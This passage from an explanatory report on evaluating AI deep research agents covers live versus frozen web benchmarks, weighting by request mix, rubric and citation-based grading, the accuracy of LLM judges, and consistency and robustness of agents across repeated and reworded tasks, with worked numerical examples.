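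Many requests come with files. The parent might send a photograph of the label under the seat, which the agent would have to read and compare with the dates in the recall notice. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) bases 100 report-writing tasks on files that student volunteers supplied, including PDFs, spreadsheets, images and videos. The agent has to combine the files' contents with what it finds in a sandbox, which is a frozen collection of web pages.

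Each task has its own sandbox containing three kinds of page. Supportive pages hold the necessary evidence, distractors are on the right subject but outdated, one-sided or inaccurate, and noise pages come from searches on loosely related topics. The distractors are ordinary web pages, not ones written to manipulate an agent. Xie and colleagues varied the size of the sandbox from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens but always included all of the supportive pages, so the evidence was harder to find in larger sandboxes.

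The strongest model Xie and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4, included 55.3% of the key points from the web pages in its reports when the sandbox held 64,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 512,000. It did no worse at using the volunteers' files, and its reports followed the instructions just as well (87.4% and 88.5%). A reader who checked only whether the reports covered the requested topics would have missed the decline. In a smaller test on 20 tasks, every model improved when the researchers removed the distractors, so the amount of text is probably not the only problem.

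The benchmark uses people's own files, but its requests are less ambiguous than most. Xie and colleagues wrote each request to fit evidence they had already gathered, so that it would have one clear interpretation. They also discarded 105 of their 280 candidate tasks, more than a third, because these had several plausible readings or no unique solution in the sandbox.

### Testing on a live web or a frozen one

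DiscoBench and DeepSearchQA send agents to the live web, whereas DR³-Eval uses stored pages and Mind-ParaWorld generates its own. A live test includes the broken links, new pages and changing prices that users will encounter, but nobody can repeat it exactly.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly results can go out of date. Its 77 tasks are everyday requests with many acceptable outcomes, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. A language model grades each result, partly by checking claims against the current versions of the pages the agent cited. Huang and colleagues graded the same finished work three times, and the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. This matters to shoppers because a recommendation is not much use once the price has gone up. Some of the fall may come from pages that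 the grader could no longer open, which it records as unverified rather than false.

Testers can still compare agents fairly on a live benchmark if they run and grade them all at about the same time. When Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days later and graded the new work promptly, scores showed no consistent decline and the ranking was stable. Their results, which are among the most recent for open requests, also show that this kind of work is still hard for newer models. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each met the benchmark's standard on only 42 of the 77 tasks.

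Results for individual questions are less stable than averages. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reran three models after five days. Of the questions close to the pass mark, 46.5% switched between pass and fail. The causes included changes in the live databases and the models' erratic use of tools, but the rerun doesn't show how much each contributed. Tao and colleagues recommend saving every search response so that someone investigating a failure can see exactly what the agent saw.

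Live tests are also slow to show how an agent handles change. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that meaningful changes to websites take a long time and can make the answer key wrong, and that sites increasingly block automated visitors. With a frozen web, a tester can make the change deliberately. For example, one version of a collection could contain the original recall notice, and another could contain the regulator's later extension. An agent that gives the same answer both times has missed the update.

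A frozen web is limited to what someone chose to put in it. Xie and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving two models live web access on some of their English tasks. The overall scores barely moved, from 48.3% to 48.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 57.1% to 57.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that the sandbox is a reliable substitute, but Qwen's overall score stayed steady partly because larger changes cancelled out. With live access, Qwen included 5.3 points more of the key web evidence but cited 8.3 points fewer of the required sources, perhaps because it found the same facts on other pages. With only two models tested, the result supports using a sandbox to compare average scores but is weak evidence about individual failures.

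The two kinds of test work best together. A high score on one fixed snapshot of the web shows only that the agent does well on that snapshot. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same agent on the live web, on a fixed snapshot and on several snapshots from different dates, and reporting the conditions under which its performance holds up.

### The mix of requests

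Even with an accurate score for each kind of request, a buyer needs to know how common each kind is to work out how often an agent will succeed. If w₁, w₂, … are the shares of each kind of request and a₁, a₂, … are the agent's success rates on them, its overall success rate is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … In the invented example below, the agent succeeds on an ambiguous request if it works out what the user meant, by asking if necessary, and on an unanswerable one if it says that the request can't be answered.

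| Kind of request | Share of requests | Agent A succeeds on | Agent B succeeds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Ambiguous | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Unanswerable | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| All requests | 100% | 71% | 74.5% |

Agent A's overall rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.71. A would score 90% on a benchmark made up only of complete questions, ten points ahead of B, but B is the better choice for these users. If 90% of the requests were complete and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, A would score higher, 85% to 78.5%. Which agent is better depends on the mix of requests, so a buyer has to know that mix.

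The mix of requests therefore has to come from the people who will use the agent. A tenants' advice service, for example, could draw 200 requests at random from its past emails and have an experienced adviser sort them. It should use the tenants' original words, because a caseworker writing a summary will already have filled in the gaps. If a quarter of the sample is ambiguous, the standard error on that share is about three percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

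The same sample would contain only about 30 unanswerable requests, though, and a 30% success rate measured on 30 requests has a standard error of more than eight percentage points. The service could search its records for more unanswerable requests, test the agent on all of them, and still give them a weight of 15% in the total.

Published usage data is a poor replacement for such a sample. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) took its mix of topics from 44,019 real research requests, but its questions may still be less vague than those requests. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.4 million searches that agents sent to a research search service. They classed 89% of a large sample of multi-search sessions as fact-seeking, and found that fewer than 0.4% of queries closely resembled questions from GAIA or three other benchmarks. But the logs contain the agents'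 queries, not the users' requests. An agent taking GAIA would also break each question into smaller searches that might not resemble it, so the low overlap is weak evidence that real use differs from benchmarks.

Some requests can't be in any sample because they don't exist yet. A new law will prompt questions no tenant has asked before, and people may bring an agent problems they would never have taken to an adviser. They may also word their requests differently once they learn what the agent does well. Ning and colleagues found that 38% of the distinct queries in their logs appeared only once, so even a very large log leaves out much of what people will ask next.

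Rare requests are also easy to miss. If a kind of request makes up one in a thousand, a sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing none, even if a wrong answer would have serious consequences. The advice service would have to write test cases for the dangerous situations it can foresee, such as an eviction due the next morning, and keep sampling requests after launch to find the ones it didn't foresee.

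## How can a research report be graded without an answer key?

Suppose the nursery asks a deep research agent which of its car seats are still safe, and gets back a twelve-page report with sixty citations. There is no single correct answer, so evaluators grade the report with a rubric, which is a list of separately marked criteria that a good report should meet, or check its claims one at a time against the pages it cites. Rubrics mainly test whether the report covers what it should, while claim checking tests whether the sources support its claims. With either method, evaluators can fail to notice that the report is missing a source that would have changed its conclusion.

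Either method takes a lot of work. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of investment reports, grading the quality of one report took each expert tens of hours. Most benchmarks therefore use LLM judges, whose errors affect the scores.

### How experts write and weight criteria

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 requests and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per request, and took more than 2,800 hours of human work. One expert drafted each request and its criteria, a second sent them back until they were good enough, and a third made the final changes. No language model wrote any of the criteria. The experts had strong science or technology backgrounds and worked on subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in every subject.

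Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Weights of 4 or 5 in either direction mark mandatory criteria, smaller ones mark optional criteria, and negative weights are for faults. For each criterion the judge gives a mark m of 1 if the report fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The report's score is then

(w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …) ÷ (the sum of the positive weights).

One request is about whether social media has done more good than harm. Three of its criteria give +5 for covering at least five areas of society, +3 for mentioning a law or policy response, and −4 for sweeping claims without citations. If these were the whole rubric, a report that covered five areas, mentioned no law or policy response, and made a few uncited sweeping claims would only partly meet the last criterion, so it would get 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of 8, or 37.5%. Sharma and colleagues also tried grading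 without partial credit, counting "partly" as "no". The same report would then get 5 out of 8, or 62.5%, because it would lose no points for the sweeping claims.

Weights let a rubric reflect how much harm different errors do, unlike a simple benchmark score. *DRACO* (2026), the 100-task benchmark Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.1, takes this furthest. Its penalties typically range from −10 to −25 outside medicine, but reach −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. However, a task's score can't fall below zero, so one dangerous report can lower the average by at most one point. A hospital comparing agents should therefore check which penalties each one incurred as well as its average score.

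### Scores, and how much they depend on the judge

On ResearchRubrics, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's product 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. These are 2025 products, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best agents. Their reports often left out things a well-informed reader would expect without having to ask, such as the side effects of a medical treatment.

DRACO comes from Perplexity, whose own product leads it. The table shows the scores that three different judges gave to the same systems.

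| System | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research, using Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |

Some of Perplexity's choices worked against its own product. The tasks came from requests where its users had seemed unhappy with an answer, and experts had to revise any task on which its product scored above 90% on a draft rubric, which happened to about 45% of tasks. But Perplexity also rewrote the requests, chose the main judge and ran the Claude models without Anthropic's research mode, which outside programs couldn't use. A buyer should want another team to repeat the result.

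Perplexity's score varied by 25 points depending on the judge, more than twice its lead over the next system under the main judge. DRACO scores in different developers' system cards are therefore comparable only if the developers used the same judge. Perplexity came first under every judge, but Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's product swapped places, although *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the two Claude models 10 and 12 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and OpenAI's product almost three points lower. It may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own, but the Claude reports may also have strengths that the other judges undervalued.

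### What a high rubric score can hide

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to draft a checklist for each of the 100 tasks in *LiveResearchBench*, and experts then reviewed the checklists. Building the whole benchmark took over 1,500 hours of human work. One checklist item is "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?", which a report would pass even if its figures were wrong. Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score, 89.3, so its reports addressed most of what the tasks required, though not necessarily correctly.

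About half of DRACO's criteria avoid this problem by specifying facts that the report must get right. These criteria are a partial answer key, so someone has to find the facts before grading and update the criteria when the facts change.

A rubric that contains no current facts can fail to show that a report is out of date. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) took 20 requests about fast-changing subjects, such as TikTok's legal status in the United States. They generated one set of reports with information from December 2025 and another with a simulated cut-off of January 2025. DeepResearch Bench's comprehensiveness score was 50.0 for both sets. The team's own method, in which an agent looks up current facts and turns them into yes-or-no questions, gave the newer reports 79.4 and the older ones 44.8. The team was comparing its own method with a rival on only 20 requests, but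 the reason for the difference is clear, since an old report can still satisfy a criterion such as "identifies the relevant law".

Scores for writing and argument can also favour an agent that has done no research. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same 101 criteria to reports on 50 expert-level tasks and checks the reports' claims separately. GPT-5 without web search scored higher than OpenAI's deep research product on soundness of analysis (6.18 to 5.29 out of 10) and on coherence, but much lower on the integrity of its information (2.11 to 7.14).

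### Checking a report claim by claim

Citation support is whether a cited page backs the claim that cites it. A full check has five steps:

1. Split the report into claims. "The recall covers 4,000 seats, all made before July" contains two, and one could be wrong. Software does this fairly well but not perfectly. The model that Han and colleagues chose for the job found about nine in ten of the claims in their reference set.
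2. Match each claim to its citation. The right link may not be the one that follows the claim. DEER's software traces a sentence without a citation back to the earlier sentences it depends on, and uses their citations. In deployed chat products, too, a different link in the same answer often supports the claim, as *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found.
3. Open the page. The link may be dead, or lead to something irrelevant. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats citing a page that doesn't exist as a separate failure from citing a real page that doesn't support the claim.
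4. Judge whether the page supports the claim. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses three verdicts: supported, insufficient and contradictory. A page that won't load counts as insufficient, since it neither confirms nor refutes anything.
5. Check the source's quality and independence. A manufacturer's press release may fully support the sentence "the seat is safe" without being good evidence for it. Three news stories based on that press release add nothing, although they look like three sources.

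The last step, checking whether a cited source is reliable, gets the least attention. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark audits the whole chain from a claim to the reliability of its source. DEER comes close because it also scores the reliability and diversity of a report's references, but references from different websites can still all be based on the same press release.

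Reports often fail the first four steps. Wang and colleagues had a judge with web access check reports on market-analysis tasks, and counted an average of 65 citation errors per report for GPT-5. In about 44 of these, the cited page didn't support the claim, and the rest were dead or irrelevant links. The count depends partly on the number of citations, since five links that don't support a claim count as five errors. A failed check also doesn't show where the error arose, so annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compare reports with the notes that other agents passed to the writing agent.

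Step four is the biggest obstacle to comparing published results. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Goo and colleagues attribute most of the difference to strict checkers rejecting good citations.

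Even a fairly accurate checker can greatly overstate the share of unsupported citations. Let u be the true share of citations that are unsupported, s the share of those that the checker flags, and r the share of supported citations that it accepts. The checker will flag us + (1 − u)(1 − r) of all citations. If 5% of citations are unsupported and the checker is right 90% of the time on both kinds, it flags 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%. That is almost three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the flagged citations are supported.

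### Perfect citations and the wrong answer

Even a perfect checker would pass some reports that reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the parent now knows that the car seat dates from September 2024, and asks whether it is under recall. In this invented example, the agent writes a four-sentence report:

| Sentence in the report | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator announced a recall in March 2025. | The regulator's March notice | Yes |
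| It covers seats made from January to June 2024. | The regulator's March notice | Yes |
| The label shows that your seat dates from September 2024. | The parent's photograph | Yes |
| The recall therefore does not cover your seat. | The March notice and the photograph | Yes |

All four sentences pass, so citation support is 100%. The regulator's notice is also about as good a source as possible. But in November 2025 the regulator extended the recall to every seat made in 2024, so the parent should stop using the seat. The agent either never found the extension or left it out, and a checker that opens only the cited pages will miss it too.

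A rubric could catch this with a heavily weighted criterion such as "states that the November extension covers the seat", but only if its author knew about the extension. Alternatively, the checker can do its own research. DREAM includes a check that turns each claim into a neutral search query and looks for evidence beyond the report's citations.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether scoring methods detect false claims that have supporting citations. They used 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a citation that supported it. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, DeepResearch Bench's citation score stayed the same, while their own factuality score fell. The citation score was bound to stay the same because every false claim had a supporting citation. The experiment therefore shows that a citation score can miss false claims, but it doesn't measure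 how many real reports are affected.

Some evidence suggests that omissions are common. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, in which deep research agents often gave strongly one-sided answers to debate-style questions. A second search will not always find what was omitted. If the agent missed the November notice because the search engine ranked it badly, a checker that uses the same engine may miss it too.

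### Can a language model do the marking?

Language models are good at deciding whether a report meets a clearly stated criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,615 such decisions about deep research reports, each with a label that people had agreed on. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria that the report met and on criteria that it didn't. Human annotators averaged 94.5% against the same final labels. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria beforehand, so judges would probably do worse on a rubric that still contained them.

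Noticing a fault that no criterion describes is much harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested this by having a language model add one specific error to copies of trajectories and reports from strong agents, leaving the rest of each copy unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that the copy contained the error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. The judge passed if it scored the original higher than the copy.

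| Where the error was | Pairs tested | Best judge | Pairs it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| The agent's use of tools | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| The final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Ties counted as misses, so a judge that gave every pair equal scores would get 0%, and these results should not be read as no better than a coin toss. But a judge whose scores vary at random will sometimes score the original higher without detecting any difference.

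The judges were especially weak at verifying evidence. GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 errors in the structure of tool use, but only 20 of the 54 errors in which a step was not properly grounded in the evidence. No judge detected more than 52% of either these grounding errors or the errors that made a final report unfaithful to its evidence. An evaluator who asks a judge for a general opinion of a report should therefore not assume that the judge has checked the sources.

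Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on stated criteria but detected only 32.5% of the errors inserted into reports. The two tests use different measures, so the size of the gap means little. Its direction still suggests that evaluators should write a separate criterion for any particular fault they are worried about, such as an outdated recall notice.

Giving the judge less to read at once also helps. When judges scored reports passage by passage, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate rose to 56.9% and GPT-5.4's rose from 38.0% to 55.3%. Some faults, such as drifting away from the question, were easier to detect in the report as a whole, so a careful evaluator would score both the passages and the full report. A single overall rating is probably the worst option. Wang and colleagues found that such ratings agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time, because a judge with a good general impression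 rarely went on to examine the details.

Simply adding more criteria may not help. Han and colleagues compared judges' scores with experts' scores on 45 reports. The average correlation was 0.67 when the judges used a few broad headings and 0.62 when they used the detailed rubric, a drop that could easily be chance with so few reports. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the judges also received an expert's notes on what an adequate report for that task must contain, probably because the notes supplied subject knowledge that the judges lacked. The correlation between two experts was 0.81.

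### Judges that can look things up

A judge that sees only the finished report can't detect when the report omits a notice. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to let a judge investigate, using 516 records of agents' work on web searches, files and databases, and office software. Judges had to decide whether the agent had succeeded, either from the record alone or with tools that let them run their own searches or inspect the files and programs the agent had changed.

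Two models did the job both ways. The figures are F1 scores, out of 100, for recognising successful work.

| Judge | All tasks, without and with tools | Multi-step searches, without and with tools | Broad searches, without and with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 → 72.4 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 60.8 → 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 72.5 |

Tools helped both models on every kind of task, by about 13 points overall. Shi and colleagues conclude that judges with tools consistently outperform even the strongest judges without them, but their results don't quite support this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with them. On the multi-step searches, several models without tools scored about 81, close to DeepSeek's 82.1 with tools. Tools clearly let a weaker judge catch up, but the main comparison doesn't show how much a strong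 judge would gain from them.

These figures could understate the benefit for research reports, because Shi and colleagues left out questions about rapidly changing facts such as prices, where a judge without web access is at the greatest disadvantage. The figures for broad searches are also somewhat uncertain because they rest on only 27 records. Six language models voted on the correct labels for these records, so a judge could score well by making the same mistakes.

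### Checking a judge against experts

A hospital that wants a judge to grade hundreds of reports on drug interactions should first have two pharmacists independently mark a sample of them, criterion by criterion, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The hospital can then check whether the judge agrees with the pharmacists about as often as they agree with each other. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared a panel of three judges with three financial analysts on 4,052 decisions. The analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time and with the judges 84.8% of the time.

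Overall agreement can be misleading, though. If the reports meet 90% of the criteria, a judge that passes everything will agree with the pharmacists 90% of the time. The hospital should therefore also measure what share of the unmet criteria the judge catches, both overall and among the criteria that would matter most to a patient.

Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to validate than verdicts with partial credit. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between judges and experts with an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts, which was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also found better agreement with two verdicts for all three judges it tested. Part of the gain is automatic, because a judge with fewer options has fewer chances to disagree with the expert. Sharma and colleagues also found that adding short examples to the criteria helped a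 little, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement on two verdicts to between 0.51 and 0.56.

How good the scores need to be depends on how the hospital will use them. *DRBench Pro* compared its final scores with three experts' ratings of 72 reports and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83. These correlations are good evidence that the scores can distinguish better reports from worse ones, but they don't show whether the judge would detect one wrong dose in an otherwise excellent report.

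The hospital can use REFLECT's method to measure how often the judge catches serious errors. The pharmacists could take 50 reports they consider sound and insert one serious error, such as a wrong dose or a deleted warning, into a copy of each. If the judge catches 45 of the 50, its detection rate is 90%, with a standard error of about four percentage points. Any serious error the judge reports in the originals is probably a false alarm.

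Goo and colleagues describe a way to set a citation checker's threshold so that it catches a chosen share of unsupported citations. The checker must score each citation, with low scores meaning weak support. The hospital would collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort them from lowest score to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, it would use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold and flag every new citation at or below it. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score.

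If new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, the chance of catching a new one is guaranteed to be at least 90%, however poor the checker is. A poor checker flags more good citations, which takes up more of the pharmacists' time. If the hospital labelled crude errors and the agent makes subtle ones, the checker will catch fewer than the hospital expects.

Once the judge is in use, disagreement among several judges can show which verdicts a person should review. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three judges split on 616 decisions, and the analysts also split on 60% of them. The pharmacists should also review a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, since judges can all make the same mistake. They should repeat the whole check if the hospital changes the judge or starts grading a different kind of work. In tests by Peng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of research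 reports, but GPT-5.4 was better at judging coding agents.

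## Does the agent perform the same when a task is repeated or reworded?

Two parents who ask the same agent the same question about their child's car seat, one in a careful sentence and the other in a hurried text, may get different answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the agent may run different searches, open different pages and reach a different conclusion each time. A benchmark score from a single run can't show how often this happens.

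*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models by repeating tasks, rewording them and making the agents' tools fail. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only a little more reliable. The evidence on repeated and reworded tasks is good, but the paper's single reliability score probably exaggerates how far reliability has fallen behind accuracy.

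### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents, because nobody can list the requests an agent will get or say exactly what counts as a failure. They looked instead at what aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries measure, and arrived at four dimensions:

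- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it does as well when the wording or the format of the data changes, or when a tool fails.
- Predictability: its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.
- Safety: it rarely breaks the rules it works under, and does little harm when it does.

Outcome consistency is the most important consistency measure. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Other measures compare the types of action the agent takes on each run, their order, and the time and money it uses.

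Robustness is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when someone rewords the questions scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better on the new wording.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

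### Two agents that are both 80% accurate

An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest would get the same benchmark score, on average, as one that solves each task with probability 0.8.

| | Always solves the same 80% | Solves every task with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of at least one success in five runs of a random task | 80% | 99.97% |
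| Chance of five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average outcome consistency measured from five runs | 1 | 0.488 |

If five tenants ask the second agent the same question about notice periods, the chance that all five get the right answer is only 33% (0.8⁵). Counting a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeds would make the same agent look almost perfect. Researchers call the first measure pass^k (success on all k runs) and the second pass@k (success on at least one), and the two are easy to confuse.

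The second agent's true outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Equivalently, outcome consistency is one minus twice the probability that two runs of the same task disagree, and here that probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Measuring the second agent's score from only five runs overestimates it. On about 33% of tasks, the agent will happen to succeed five times in a row and get a perfect score of 1. With K runs of each task, the average measured score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K, which here is 0.36 + 0.64/5 = 0.488. With only one run, every agent would score 1. An evaluator can remove this bias by subtracting the measured score from 1, multiplying the result by K/(K − 1), and subtracting that from 1. For the second agent, this gives 1 − 0.512 × 5/4 = 0.36, which is the true score.

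Rabanser and colleagues don't make this adjustment. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where they publish their results, they say they want to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what would happen over many more. They also say their preprint's formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. In *New Paper*, their essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Because of the error in the formula, those figures are the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed, so they aren't comparable with the corrected scores below.

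### How the tests worked

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 public GAIA questions, using tools for browsing the web, running code and reading files. Each also attempted 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays an airline customer and the agent can change bookings or issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. The GAIA results are more relevant to search agents.

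Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Results still vary at zero because of tiny rounding differences and changes in server load.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another test, software gave each tool call a 20% chance of going wrong, usually through a timeout or a server error. A further test changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

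### What happened on repeated runs

On GAIA, the 15 agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Gemini 3.5 Flash can be compared with the two invented agents because its accuracy, listed as 79.2% on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, is close to theirs. Its consistency was 0.84, which is closer to the 1 that the first agent would average over five runs than to the second agent's 0.488.

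A score of 0.84 still leaves a lot of variation. A question's score drops by 0.64 if the agent is right on one or four of five runs, and by 0.96 if it is right on two or three. The average drop of 0.16 therefore means that the agent got between 17% and 25% of the questions right on some runs and wrong on others. It got between 59% and 74% of the questions right on all five runs. Adjusted for the small number of runs, the score is about 0.80, so if someone asks this agent a GAIA question twice, there is about a 10% chance that one answer is right and the other wrong.

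Consistency scores mean little without accuracy, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent too. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent got only 12.9% right but also scored 0.84 for consistency.

Changes to live web pages between runs don't account for all of the inconsistency. On the customer-service tasks, which don't use the web, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer.

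Agents tended to take the same types of action on each run but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. The order matters to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but a different route can still be a good one. The agents' use of time and money also varied a lot, especially on harder questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

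GAIA's short answers are easy to compare across repeated runs, but long reports can vary much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity request ten times in April 2026. They measured the overlap between two reports as the number of items in both, divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.12 for named things, such as organisations, hacking groups and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. Since a typical report cited 79 addresses, two reports usually had one or two in common.

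This is a problem for anyone who needs a complete list. The tenth report was still adding names that the first nine had left out, so a nursery that ran its recall search once might miss recalls that a second run would find. The differences don't show that the reports reached different conclusions or that any of them was wrong, because different pages can support the same fact and an open-ended request may have hundreds of relevant sources. Pykälä and Kaski tested only one agent with one request. They found more overlap for subjects with a small, well-known set of names, such as hacking groups, so a list of recalled car seats might also be more stable.

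### What happened when the wording changed

Rewording GAIA questions lowered most agents' accuracy. Scores for robustness to wording ranged from 0.66 to 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88, so its accuracy fell from about 79% to 70%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69. On the customer-service tasks, most of the strongest models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can do only a few things with a booking, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On the open web, the same misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

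Some of the loss may come from flaws in the paraphrases. Software discarded any shorter than ten characters, but this check would not catch a paraphrase that had dropped a detail, and GAIA questions often depend on every detail. Paraphrasing can also make a question easier. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Its paraphrase names France and Paris, which the original left the agent to work out.

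Average accuracy can also hide the effect of rewording. In *AGENTEVAL*, Gao (2026) ran a smaller test on τ-bench's retail tasks, with 96 pairs of runs that differed only in the wording of the customer's return request. The outcome changed in five pairs. One model completed 31 of its 32 returns under each wording, but the return it failed was different each time. A robustness ratio would still give that model a perfect score. Gao notes that chance could also have caused the changes, since the agent and the simulated customer both vary from run to run.

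### Tool failures and format changes

Most agents still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to tool failures, and all 15 scored at least 0.91 for robustness to format changes. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents can handle a server error but not a casual rephrasing.

The tool-failure test was milder than it sounds, though. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before it reports an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. With 20% of calls failing at first, the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.105). The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope if a regulator's website were down all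 afternoon.

### Confidence and broken rules

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. Claude models did especially well. But on GAIA, discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, did not clearly improve, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Calibration can improve without discrimination because an agent that is right 80% of the time is well calibrated if it reports 80% confidence in every answer, even though this doesn't show which answers are wrong. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the calibration score rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

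On the customer-service tasks, discrimination generally improved in recent models but was still close to chance for most models. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An LLM judge decided what counted as a violation, so the violation results depend on the judge's accuracy.

### How slowly has reliability improved?

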